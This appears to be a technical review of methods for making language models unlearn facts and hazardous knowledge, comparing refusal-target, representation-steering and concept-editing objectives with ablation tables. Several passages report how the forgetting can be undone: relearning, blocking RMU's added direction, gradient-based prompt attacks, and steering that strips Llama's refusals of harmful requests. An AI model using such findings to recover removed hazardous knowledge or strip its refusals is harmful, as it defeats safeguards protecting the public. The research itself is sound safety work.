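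Peleg and colleagues wrote the refusal in each model's own words. They asked the model about things that don't exist or that nobody recorded, such as the currency of Thalvoria, and took its usual reply, which for Llama was "I am unable to verify this information." They then put "Unfortunately," in front. The first token of the reply carries half the weight in both loss terms, because a wrong first token makes the rest of the reply go wrong.

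JensUn++ balances the forget and retain gradients, because the forget gradient is much larger early in training and the retain gradient is much larger later. It multiplies the forget loss by the size of the retain gradient divided by the size of the forget gradient. It measures both sizes at the logits, which adds almost no computation, and skips the step when either loss is below 0.00001. The developer's weight f (0.33 in the main Llama runs) then sets the ratio between the two gradients.

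Each forget question is paired with a retain question in the same format, and some pairs share nearly all their wording. For example, "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" goes with "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" The model can't refuse based on the sentence pattern, because some questions with that pattern need a normal answer.

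### What happens without each part

Peleg and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget 25 facts about one topic, the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, and tested it with reworded, reversed and indirect questions.

| Version | Leak rate | Accuracy on retain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 51.1% |
| Full JensUn++ | 0% | 50.5% |
| Refusal only at the start of the reply | 48% | 50.6% |
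| No "Unfortunately" | 8% | 49.2% |
| No loss on the inserted answer tokens | 0% | 48.8% |
| No pairing | 0% | 48.0% |
| No gradient balancing, higher learning rate | 0% | 49.8% |

A near-zero refusal loss is poor evidence that a model has forgotten a fact. The 48% (12 of the 25 facts) came from a model whose training loss had dropped below one millionth, but that loss only measured whether the model refused the training questions at the first word. A different wording could make "Unfortunately" slightly less likely, and training had not changed what the model would say once it started to answer.

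The answers in this test are only one to four words long, so interrupting half-finished answers can't fully explain the improvement. If the answer is a single number, the model has revealed the fact before a refusal can interrupt it. The mixed examples probably also help because they are harder. Once the model refuses the training questions with near certainty, the gradient is close to zero and the weights barely change, whereas the mixed examples keep the updates going.

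The size of the effect is uncertain. Peleg and colleagues chose the learning rate for the full method on this same topic, and the leak rate is very sensitive to the learning rate. The full method leaked 96% of the facts at a learning rate of 0.000001, 4% at twice that rate and none at three times that rate. They ran the version without mid-answer refusals only at the highest of these rates, and it might have done better with its own tuning.

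The 8% for the version without "Unfortunately" represents only two facts, so a second run could easily change it. "Sorry" and "Actually" also brought leaks to zero, so the exact word isn't essential, though accuracy on retain questions was 2 to 3 points lower with them. Pairing made no difference to JensUn++'s leak rate, but without it the leak rate rose from 4% to 40% for gradient difference and from 36% to 72% for PDU.

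### The cost of each replacement

Refusals can spread to harmless questions. Peleg and colleagues tested this with ten questions that use "Challenger" in other senses, such as the Dodge car and the deepest point in the ocean. The models had trained on a narrower set, with no retain questions of this kind. JensUn put "No" in its replies to six of the ten, often repeatedly, and to two when the word was in lower case. JensUn++ refused none. Ten questions is a small sample, and JensUn++ still lost some knowledge close to the target. After the full training, its accuracy on questions about the shuttle itself, as opposed to the disaster, fell from 44% to 36%.

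Substitute answers can be fluent and false. After Eldan and Russinovich's training, the model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director". This is harmless for a fictional character, but inventing a real person's birthplace or illness could be worse than disclosing the true one. Mekala and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misinformation. Training on several wrong answers lowers the model's confidence, so they suggest filtering out low-confidence replies when the model is in use.

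A flat target tends to produce gibberish. In the test by Entesari and colleagues, a language model judge gave PDU's TOFU answers 7.8 out of 10 for fluency, against 9.4 for DPO with refusals. They consider the low score a side effect of successful forgetting. Peleg and colleagues measured gibberish more directly after unlearning four real-world topics in a row from Llama 3.2 3B. Their judge classed 80% of PDU's answers to forget questions as gibberish, 77% of JensUn's, 25% of NPO's and none of JensUn++'s. The judge disagreed with human raters on only 4 of 278 answers.

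Gibberish also shows a user that someone has tampered with the topic, which can matter for privacy because it points to what the developer removed. A polite refusal can reveal the same thing if the model answers similar questions normally. A plausible wrong answer hides the unlearning best, so a user has no way to tell that it is wrong.

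## Objectives that steer internal representations

Every objective described so far computes its loss on the model's output. Representation steering computes its loss on intermediate activations, so its replacement target is an internal state. The later layers then produce the answer from that state.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Zephyr 7B, the model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers. For each token, it keeps an activation, a list of 4,096 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Each layer contains attention, which copies information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one token at a time.

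### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues, works as follows.

1. Choose a layer.
2. Draw 4,096 random numbers between 0 and 1 and rescale the list to length 1. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squares.) This is the direction u, which stays the same throughout training.
3. Run forget text through the model up to the chosen layer and measure how far each token's activation is from c × u, where c is a scale that the developer sets.
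4. Run retain text through the model and a frozen copy of the original, and measure how far apart their activations are for each token.
5. Adjust the MLP weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it to reduce both distances.

RMU loss = average over forget tokens of |h − c × u|² + λ × average over retain tokens of |h − h_ref|²

Here h is a token's activation in the model being trained, h_ref is its activation in the original model, λ is again the retain weight, and the vertical bars denote length. Training doesn't require the layers above the chosen one, which saves memory.

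The scale c sets how far the forget activations have to move. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that forgetting comes from increasing the norm of these activations so that later layers can't process them. The choice of layer determines how much of the model's computation happens before the disruption.

The retain weight limits the damage to the model's other abilities. On Zephyr 7B, RMU's usual settings are layer 7, a scale of 6.5 and a retain weight of 1,200. The retain term starts at 0. Suppose a forget activation has length 3 and lies at right angles to u. Its initial loss is 3² + 6.5², or about 51. A drift of only 0.2 in the activations on retain text adds about as much to the loss (1,200 × 0.2² = 48), so the model has to keep those activations almost unchanged.

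These settings don't transfer between models or versions of the method. The earlier version, CUT, used a direction based on topic keywords and a scale of 50. Its retain weight was 5,000 for Zephyr 7B and 7 for Yi 34B.

### Why the answers turn into nonsense

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain how RMU affects the output in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. If RMU fully succeeds, every token of a forget text has nearly the same activation, c × u. The later layers then receive the same input whatever the question was, so the next word no longer depends on the question. To check this, they generated 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest logit at every step. These logits were generally lower in the RMU model than in the original, meaning the RMU model was less confident in its words.

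*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* examines the activations of a Zephyr 7B model trained with RMU. On hazardous prompts, the norm of the activations rose sharply where training had steered them. Asked about a flu mutation, the model wrote "The" and then mostly blank lines. When the model was prevented from writing in the direction RMU had added, its answers became coherent again and part of the hazardous knowledge returned, so some of the forgetting is shallow.

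The constant activation also helps explain why RMU resists attacks that use gradients to choose tokens to add to a prompt. If the activation stays near c × u whatever the tokens are, the gradient is close to zero and can't guide the search. Li and colleagues tried such an attack on two prompts. It succeeded on the original Yi 34B in under 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because a near-zero gradient shows only that this particular search fails.

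### Adaptive RMU

Dang, Pham and colleagues also tried RMU at every layer of Zephyr 7B from the third to the last, with the scale fixed at 6.5. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the forget activations started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 and barely changed.

A plausible reason is that adding one large vector is much easier than cancelling the combined output of all the earlier layers, which differs from token to token. If the updated layers add a vector of length 6.5 at right angles to an activation of length 3, the activation's direction turns by 65 degrees. If the activation has length 40, its direction turns by only 9 degrees, and the later layers can still use most of the information in it.

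Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed scale with a multiple of the original activation's length:

Adaptive RMU target = k × |h_ref| × u

The paper tried k values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and reported results for 5. In the example, the target's length becomes 15 in the early layer and 200 in the later one.

| Zephyr 7B, layer 7 | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
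| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

At layer 7 the gain is small, given that chance accuracy is 25%, and general knowledge falls by another 1.8 points. Adaptive RMU helps more at later layers, where RMU's fixed scale fails. That comparison is somewhat unfair to RMU, because a developer could also raise its scale, c, for a later layer. Adaptive RMU's practical advantage is a shorter search, since one value of k can serve every layer while c needs tuning for each. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still uses both methods as baselines.

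### LUNAR

LUNAR, the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), aims to avoid gibberish output by steering the model's activations towards those it already produces when it responds that it can't answer.

*TULIP* (2026), which describes a later unlearning method, sets out LUNAR's calculation. The developer first collects reference prompts that the original model already declines, such as harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist. The direction r is the difference between two averages:

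r = average activation on the reference prompts − average activation on the forget set

LUNAR loss = average over the forget set of |a − (a_ref + c × r)| + average over the retain set of |a − a_ref|

Here a is the output of the MLP at the chosen layer, and a_ref is its value in the original model. Training changes only the output projection weights of selected MLPs.

At c = 1, the average forget activation equals the average reference activation. When asked for Tamsin Oduya's birthplace, the model would be in roughly the same state as when asked about a novelist who never existed, and it would reply in its usual words.

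RMU pushes the activations of every forget token towards a single point, which would erase the differences between forget questions if training fully succeeded. LUNAR keeps these differences because it shifts every forget activation by the same vector, c × r. Subtracting c × r from a perfectly trained LUNAR model's activations would restore the original ones, so the method leaves the information in place by design.

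The LUNAR paper claims state-of-the-art forgetting, including when deletion requests arrive one after another. It also argues that evaluations should score how controlled a model's behavior is on forgotten topics, since hallucinations and gibberish are failures too.

### Replacing the random vector with a meaningful direction

If forgetting depends mainly on the length of the activations, a developer could steer them in any direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond forgetting* with directions that represent concepts such as truthfulness or refusal.

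To find a direction, they collected two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as harmful and harmless instructions. They recorded the original model's activations on both sets and fitted a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights, rescaled to length 1, gave the direction v. The target for forget text was h_ref + c × v, and the retain term was of the same kind as in RMU. The forget text was the WMDP biology and cyber material, and the retain text came from Wikipedia.

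The table compares meaningful directions with random ones. The last column gives accuracy on the forgotten WMDP questions, where lower is better. All figures are percentages.

| Direction and model | What the test measured | Original | Random | Meaningful | WMDP accuracy (random / meaningful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Zephyr 7B | Correct choices on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 25.6 / 28.2 |
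| Positive sentiment, Zephyr 7B | Negative film reviews that the model called positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 | 25.4 / 26.5 |
| Refusal, Llama 3 8B | Harmless instructions that the model refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 34.0 / 31.8 |
| "Name the capital", Mistral 7B | Capitals named from a country alone, with no instruction | 11.9 | 7.7 | 70.4 | 25.6 / 26.6 |
| Five worked examples, Qwen2.5 7B | School math problems solved without examples | 10.1 | 6.8 | 47.2 | 58.8 / 41.6 |

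In the first four rows, the random and meaningful directions produced about the same amount of forgetting, which fits Li and colleagues' view that the direction matters little for forgetting. Qwen is an exception. The random direction barely lowered its WMDP accuracy from 64.4. The meaningful direction lowered it much further but also cut its general knowledge score from 71.8 to 58.7.

The direction has to stay the same during training. When Dang and colleagues drew a new random vector at every step, Zephyr's WMDP accuracy fell only from 54.4 to 53.1, whereas a fixed vector lowered it to 26.5. The changing targets cancelled each other out, and the activations stayed almost identical to the original model's.

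More worryingly, the model also handled film reviews and harmless instructions differently, though neither is in the forget set, so training must have moved its activations on those too. This is probably because the retain set contained only encyclopedia text, and nothing in the loss kept the model's behavior on instructions from changing. Any steering method with a similar retain set could affect unrelated text in the same way. The effect would be harder to notice with a random direction, because there is no particular behavior to look for.

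Random directions aren't always harmless either. With one, Mistral 7B failed to label 93% of positive reviews as either positive or negative. According to the paper, the capitals direction left unrelated tasks unaffected, but its figures show that steering for one task sometimes damaged another. After steering towards "name the language this person speaks", Zephyr's score on capitals dropped from 24.6 to 0.7, compared with 11.2 for a random direction.

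The choice of target therefore affects some of the model's general behavior as well as its replies about the forgotten topic. LUNAR steers towards refusal-like states by design, so a developer who uses it should check how often the model refuses ordinary requests. The forget text can also be a security risk. When Dang and colleagues used it to remove the refusal direction, Llama's refusals of harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. They acknowledge that steering may only mask the knowledge.

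### Why steering might reach more phrasings

Li and colleagues wanted RMU to unlearn a whole field from limited samples, so they kept the WMDP questions out of the training data. The argument that steering should generalize this way has four premises.

1. The loss contains no answer tokens, so nothing ties forgetting to "Lisbon" rather than to "B" or "Lisbonne".
2. Every answer depends on the activations at the chosen layer, whatever the format of the question.
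3. Questions with the same meaning produce similar activations at that layer.
4. The steered state follows the meaning and not the tokens. It appears whenever someone asks for the forgotten fact, and it doesn't appear when a harmless question uses the same words.

If all four hold, a steered model should fail every row of the Oduya table while answering other questions normally.

Steering objectives don't use answer tokens, but this may matter less than it seems. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) argues that steering has much the same effect as lowering the probability of the forget text. The paper adds a small random vector to an activation and expands the loss around the original point. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise has no preferred direction. The second-order term is positive wherever the loss curves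 upwards, so the expected loss on the forget text rises, which is also the aim of gradient ascent. However, the derivation assumes small noise and RMU adds one large vector, so the argument is better read as an analogy.

The dependence on the chosen layer also holds, but RMU steers tokens one by one, and later layers can still use any token in the question that training has not steered.

Questions with the same meaning may not have similar representations at the chosen layer. Early layers probably stay closer to the wording than middle layers do, and RMU's usual steering coefficient works only in early layers. Adaptive RMU also works in middle layers, which might help with paraphrases and translations, but its paper tested it only on multiple-choice questions, so this is a guess.

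Held-out probes most directly test the last premise, that the steered state depends on the meaning of the input, and RMU's training does not guarantee it. A model can distinguish the WMDP documents from the encyclopedia text in the retain set by subject or by vocabulary alone, with equally low loss. A retain set on neighboring subjects would make it harder to rely on vocabulary, but Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different, because similar text retaught the model the forgotten material.

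*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* suggests how RMU's steering begins. RMU's code changes the output weights of MLP neurons but not their input weights, so neurons that already fired on hazardous text would now write the random vector. If this is right, forgetting tracks meaning only as well as those neurons did before unlearning. The note's own tests of this idea were inconclusive.

RMU's success on WMDP is not conclusive evidence that it generalizes to unseen phrasings. The biology forget set includes the papers the experts used to write the questions, so the forget set and the questions share much of their vocabulary.

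Forgetting spreads beyond the exact topic. When Li and colleagues used RMU to make Zephyr 7B forget international and professional law, accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. These drops would occur whether the model had learned to react to legal ideas or to legal words. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this kind of damage to pushing representations in a random direction, which ignores the overlap between wanted and unwanted knowledge inside the model.

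Two kinds of probe can separate meaning from vocabulary. The indirect question about the author of *The Harbour Auditor* tests for the forgotten fact without using Oduya's name. A request to translate "Tamsin Oduya is at the door" into French uses the name but doesn't require the fact. Dang, Hoang and colleagues found that a single word from the forget set can disrupt a steered model's answer to a harmless question, which counts against the last premise.

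## Methods that target a concept instead of a text

The methods described so far learn what to forget from passages or question-answer pairs, so the forgetting may depend on the wording of those texts. Other methods target the concept the texts are about. Ye and colleagues argue that users can ask for a fact in endless ways, but the model must recognize the same concept each time. If an edit stops the model from recognizing Stephen King, the format of a question about him should no longer matter.

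This leaves open what in a model counts as the concept. Four methods define it differently, and the definition affects which questions they cover.

### ROCR: handling one name as another

Ye and colleagues' Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR) builds on earlier findings about how language models recall facts. In the early layers, attention gathers information about a person at the last token of their name, so the activation at "King" comes to represent Stephen King. MLPs then add facts about him to this activation, and later layers use it to produce the answer.

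An MLP has two weight matrices. The first turns a token's activation into a longer list of neuron values, and the second, W, turns those values into the MLP's output. ROCR changes only W, in three steps.

1. Run five chat-style sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and average the neuron values at the last token of the name. Call this average k.
2. Record the average activation at the same token, and at the last token of the new name, such as "Donald Trump". The Trump average minus the King average is the redirection R.
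3. Solve for a change in W that adds R to the MLP's output when the neuron values are k, and adds nothing for other text.

To represent other text, ROCR records neuron values on 100,000 Wikipedia entries and finds the directions that they don't use. The matrix P keeps only the part of a list of neuron values that lies in those unused directions. The change in W then has a closed form:

change in W = R kᵀP (k kᵀP + I)⁻¹

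Here kᵀ is k written as a row and I is the identity matrix. Because P is a projection, the formula simplifies to

change in W = R (Pk)ᵀ ÷ (1 + |Pk|²)

The edit is rank one, meaning it is one column multiplied by one row. For a token with neuron values m, it adds R × (Pk · m) ÷ (1 + |Pk|²) to the output. If |Pk|² is 9, the edit adds 9/10 of R at the name itself, where m equals k. It adds 45% of R for a token whose Pk · m is half as large, and nothing for a token whose neuron values lie entirely in the directions that Wikipedia text uses.

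This protection can also weaken the edit. Text about a famous person probably appears among the 100,000 entries, and Pk gets smaller as more of k lies in used directions. Few directions are likely to be strictly unused after that much text, so in practice the method probably has to include nearly unused ones.

ROCR needs no training. One edit to Llama 3 8B took 21 seconds on an A100 GPU, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO. The 21 seconds exclude the Wikipedia calculation, which a developer runs once per model. ROCR also doesn't need a forget set, and the DPO time excludes the work of writing one.

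The edit carries over to other formats, but unevenly. After edits to layers 4, 5 and 6 of Llama 3 8B, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 46% to 13% on plain questions but only from 71% to 54% on multiple choice. Editing early layers worked best, perhaps because the model has not yet formed the concept in the very first layers and has already recalled the facts by the later ones.

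### Which concept to redirect to

Ye and colleagues tried to make a model forget well-known people by redirecting them to other concepts. They tested two things, Minecraft and avocado, and four people, ranging in popularity from Donald Trump through Tim Cook and Haruki Murakami to the obscure Augustin Chaho. Among the four people, forgetting followed popularity almost exactly, and Trump worked best. The things worked slightly worse overall, though Minecraft still did well. A likely explanation is that the model knows more about a popular concept, so there is more to displace the original facts.

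They also tried two targets that are not concepts at all.

- **Random noise.** This version replaces the Trump activation with a random vector of the same length as the original activation. It forgot slightly less than standard ROCR, perhaps because it blocks the old facts without giving the model any others to use.
- **A refusal vector.** This version searches for a shift in the activation that makes the model reply "Unfortunately I can't". It beat standard ROCR on some tests and was strongest on plain questions, but its results varied more between formats.

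Standard ROCR was the most consistent of the three and affected the retain set least. The refusal result suggests that a refusal produced by editing the name can still depend on the question format.

The targets that work best for forgetting also make the model less accurate. When King was redirected to Trump, the model denied that King wrote horror books and said that his family settled in Queens when he was 11. When he was redirected to Tim Cook, it called him "Stephen Cook" and said that he ran Apple. A famous target of the same kind makes such false claims sound plausible. Ye and colleagues suggest that developers could instead train the model on a fictional person from the start and use that person as a common target for later edits.

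### ELM: training away from the expert

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). ELM still trains on passages, but it specifies the concept with two prompts placed before each passage. One presents the text as written by an expert in the concept, such as bioweapons, and the other as written by a novice who knows nothing about it.

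The idea is to use the model as a classifier. By Bayes' rule, text that becomes more likely after the expert prompt is text that the model would attribute to an expert. ELM trains the model to make such text less likely. For each next token, the training target is

target probability ∝ p × (p_novice ÷ p_expert)^η

where p is the original model's probability without either prompt, the other two are its probabilities after the novice and expert prompts, and η sets the strength. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

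The target is much more extreme than a novice's answer, because the main experiments set η to 500. Suppose that after "Harry Potter studies", the original model gives "magic" a probability of 0.50 and "art" 0.10. These probabilities are 0.52 and 0.100 with the expert prompt, and 0.50 and 0.101 with the novice prompt. The ratio of novice to expert probability is 0.96 for "magic" and 1.01 for "art". Raised to the power 500, these ratios become about three billionths and 145. Nearly all the target probability therefore goes to "art", although "magic" is still far more likely than "art" with the novice prompt.

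ELM adds a retain loss that keeps the model's predictions on other text unchanged. Smaller models also need a fluency loss. For this loss, ELM generates text from the target distribution, starting from a sentence that suggests a change of topic, and trains the model to produce it. Without the fluency loss, Zephyr 7B wrote gibberish about the erased subject, but Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B stayed fluent.

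All the weight changes are in low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to layers 4 to 7 in Zephyr. Training those layers without the low-rank restriction lowered Zephyr's general knowledge score from 58.5 to 45.2, while training only the adapters lowered it to 56.6.

The evidence on formats comes from training on the WMDP biology and cyber texts and testing with four-option questions. On Zephyr 7B, ELM reduced biology accuracy from 64.4% to 29.7%, about the same as RMU (30.5%). The gap was larger on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where accuracy fell from 71.3% to 32.2% with ELM and to 46.2% with RMU.

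In a second test, Gandikota and colleagues used extracts from the Harry Potter books to train Llama 2 7B Chat to forget them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the stories fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, still well above chance. The model that Eldan and Russinovich released, which was trained on generic replacement text, scored 58.6%, even though its written completions had almost stopped revealing the books.

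When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the target with a random one as a control, Zephyr's biology accuracy stayed at 57.9%, which supports using the expert and novice prompts. However, its cyber accuracy dropped almost as far as with full ELM. The models' outputs about erased subjects are readable but can be strange. When one model was asked about a protein of the Epstein-Barr virus, its answer drifted to the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*. All the tests were in English.

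### Restricting training to where the model looks up facts

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, restrict which weights an objective can change, so their method works with many of the losses already described. They argue that a model recalls a fact in two stages. Early MLPs look up the facts about a subject and add them to the subject's activation, and later parts of the model extract the one relevant to the question and format it as an answer. If unlearning damages only the extraction stage, the model may still extract the fact another way when given a different kind of question.

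To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers on the model's activations at each layer to predict which sport each of 1,567 athletes plays: basketball, baseball or football. Accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma 7B, and in layers 2 to 8 of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, so they let training change only the MLPs in those layers.

For more varied facts, which have no short list of answers to classify, they measured how much each MLP affects the answer through the parts of the model that extract it.

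In one test, the model was trained to forget which sport the basketball players play. The loss was −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right sport. Its gradient on the answer's logit is proportional to p, so it shrinks as the model forgets, which avoids the runaway updates of gradient ascent. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten players in the training wording and in multiple choice, along with general knowledge, all in percentages.

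| Weights that training could change | Training wording | Multiple choice | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |

Attribution patching and causal tracing select the parts of a model with the most effect on its output. After an edit to the parts selected by attribution patching, the model failed every question in the training wording but still answered 77% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. This fits the argument that the edit disrupted the stage that extracts the fact but left the fact itself in place.

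The advantage of training only the lookup MLPs over training all weights is less convincing. Every forgotten answer in this test is "basketball" and no retained answer is, so a model that learned only to avoid that word would do perfectly. With four options, chance is 25%, so the scores of 11.0% and 19.6% suggest avoidance.

A second test avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the model to assign each a wrong sport. Only edits to the lookup MLPs carried over meaningfully to multiple choice, where the model gave the new answer over 40% more often than after edits to any other choice of weights. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the forgotten information came back after edits to the lookup MLPs, and up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. But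 training all weights was competitive on this measure.

The evidence on paraphrases is weaker. On a set of general facts, the lookup edits gave the best results on reworded prompts when the model learned all the changes at once. When it learned them in four batches, editing a random selection of weights did better. The reworded prompts also require the answer in its original form, so they are a milder test than multiple choice.

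### PISCES: removing features from the weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) defines a concept as a group of features, examples or words that share a property and are represented inside the model. Its method, PISCES, looks for that representation in the MLP output weights. Each neuron has an output vector, which the MLP scales by the neuron's value and adds to the activation. One vector often mixes several concepts, so deleting whole neurons would damage other knowledge.

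PISCES separates the mixture with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pick two to five words typical of the concept, with the help of word counts from its Wikipedia article, and add similar tokens automatically. For the culture of Greece, "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" led to a list that included the German "Griechenland".
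2. Find the features that most raise or lower the probability of those tokens. A person then discards any that mix in other subjects, such as a feature that covers Italians, Egyptians and Americans as well as Greece.
3. Find the neurons whose output vectors contain a selected feature strongly.
4. Set the feature to a large negative value in each of those vectors, rebuild the vector and put it back in the model.

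The negative value in step 4 makes the edited neurons stop supporting the concept and push against it. This may make forgetting more thorough, but some of the effect could be suppression of knowledge stored elsewhere in the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, with 50 open-ended questions on each. They tried 100 settings for every method and chose the best using separate questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. The last column shows accuracy after they trained the edited models further on text about the concept, with the answers filtered out.

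| Model | Method | Questions on the concept | Questions on similar topics | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

On each model, the difference in forgetting between PISCES and its best rival was within the margin of error. PISCES had a clearer advantage in resisting relearning and, on Gemma, in preserving knowledge of similar topics. Even so, relearning restored half to two-thirds of the original accuracy, so the edit had not removed all the knowledge.

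This comparison shows that the edit works on questions that weren't used to make it, but all of those questions were open-ended. PISCES doesn't depend on how a question is worded, and adversarial prompts had a negligible effect in the preliminary tests. That is a reason to expect the forgetting to carry over to multiple choice, which this comparison didn't test.

PISCES can erase only what the autoencoder has learned as a feature. It worked best on concepts with clear features, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and less well on uranium. It also requires an autoencoder for the model's MLP layers, and if nobody has published one, the developer has to train it, which takes a lot of compute.

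### When the question leaves out the name

The last column of the table covers the earlier indirect question about Tamsin Oduya, "The author of *The Harbour Auditor* comes from which city?" Its entries are predictions based on how each method works, not test results.

| Method | What stands for the concept | Would it block the indirect question? |
|---|---|---|
| ROCR | The neuron values at the end of a name | Probably not |
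| ELM | A domain, as the model tells expert from novice text | Likely for a broad subject, doubtful for one person |
| Mechanistic unlearning | The layers that look up facts about a subject | Doubtful |
| PISCES | Directions that promote a set of related words | Yes, if the model has a clear feature for her |

ROCR acts on tokens whose neuron values resemble those at the end of "Tamsin Oduya", and the indirect question contains no such token. The model has to work out who wrote the book, and if it does so only after the edited layers, it could retrieve "Lisbon" unaffected by the edit. Pen names pose the same problem. Stephen King also published as Richard Bachman, and an edit built from sentences about "Stephen King" may not apply to a question about Bachman. The five adversarial prompts that Ye and colleagues print don't test this, because they all name King, one of them by surname only.

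Reverse questions are also difficult for ROCR, such as which novelist was born in Lisbon on 4 March 1961. The name "Oduya" appears only in the answer, so the model has already written it by the time the edit can act on it.

The lookup edits have a similar timing problem. In the athlete tests, the training prompts name the athlete, so training changes the early MLPs so that they stop attaching a sport to that name. If a prompt doesn't name the athlete, the model first has to identify the person, and it may then look up the sport in later layers that training did not change.

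ELM's results are more encouraging for whole subjects. The WMDP questions are about particular viruses or software tools and don't have to mention bioweapons or hacking, yet accuracy on them fell almost to chance. A single person is a harder case, because passages about Oduya would name her repeatedly and the model might tell expert text from novice text mainly by her name.

PISCES edits the neurons that write a concept, and the edit applies wherever those neurons become active, so it doesn't depend on a name in the prompt. But its tests covered subjects with a lot of public text, and an autoencoder is unlikely to have a separate feature for a little-known novelist. Erasing a broader feature such as "Lisbon" instead would damage what the model knows about the city.

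Oduya's request covers only her birthplace, but ROCR would change everything the model says about her. ELM and PISCES also aim at whole subjects, so all three would tend to over-forget. Guo and colleagues' approach can target a single fact because the developer lists the facts to forget, but it therefore gives less assurance about facts that are not on the list.

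## Tuning methods to equal strength before comparing them

How much a model forgets depends on the objective and on the learning rate, the number of training steps and the weights on the forget and retain losses. A badly damaged model fails questions in every wording, format and language, so an objective can seem to generalize well just because the developer applied it at greater strength than the others.

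### What happens when the settings change

Peleg and colleagues published the parameter sweeps behind their comparison of unlearning methods. Their test set, SUITE, has questions in several forms on 25 facts per topic, so each fact counts for 4 percentage points.

The table shows NPO on Llama 3.2 3B, trained only on direct questions about the Challenger disaster. Direct questions name the topic and ask for the fact. Learning rates are in millionths, so 9 means 0.000009. The fluency score measures how varied the word pairs and triples are in the model's answers to 500 ordinary requests, so repetitive text scores low. For answer quality, a language model judge compares the unlearned model's answers with the original model's, and 50% means they are equally good.

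| Learning rate | Direct questions leaked | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency | Answer quality | Accuracy on retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 58.0 | 752 | – | 27.7% |
| 9 | 16% | 56.7 | 690 | 41.3% | 76.5% |
| 20 | 4% | 34.7 | 81 | 5.1% | 85.7% |
| 60 | 4% | 32.8 | 27 | 4.5% | 92.0% |

Raising the rate from 9 to 20 reduced the leaks from four facts to one. It also cut the general knowledge score to 34.7, close to the 25 expected from guessing, and made the model's ordinary answers extremely repetitive, so much of the extra forgetting is probably a lost ability to answer questions.

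In the last column, accuracy on the retain questions kept rising as the damage to the model increased. These questions were reworded from the retain set, and NPO's retain term trains the model on their answers. A developer who checked only the leak rate and these questions would have chosen the most damaged model.

Using one learning rate for every method doesn't equalize their strength either. In sweeps that trained on both direct and reverse questions, gradient difference leaked no facts at a rate of 1 millionth, while PDU leaked all of them. Peleg and colleagues ended up using a rate of 0.5 for gradient difference and 8 for NPO on the same model. Leakage can also change abruptly with the learning rate. On Qwen3.5 9B, PDU leaked 64% of the facts at 3 millionths and 4% at 4 millionths.

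Loss weights matter as much. The next table shows PDU on Ministral 3 3B with four retain weights and the same learning rate.

| Retain weight | Direct and indirect questions leaked | Reverse questions leaked | Facts leaked by any question | Accuracy on retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 12% | 24% | 43.1% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 8% | 20% | 45.5% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 24% | 40% | 45.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 72% | 76% | 49.2% |

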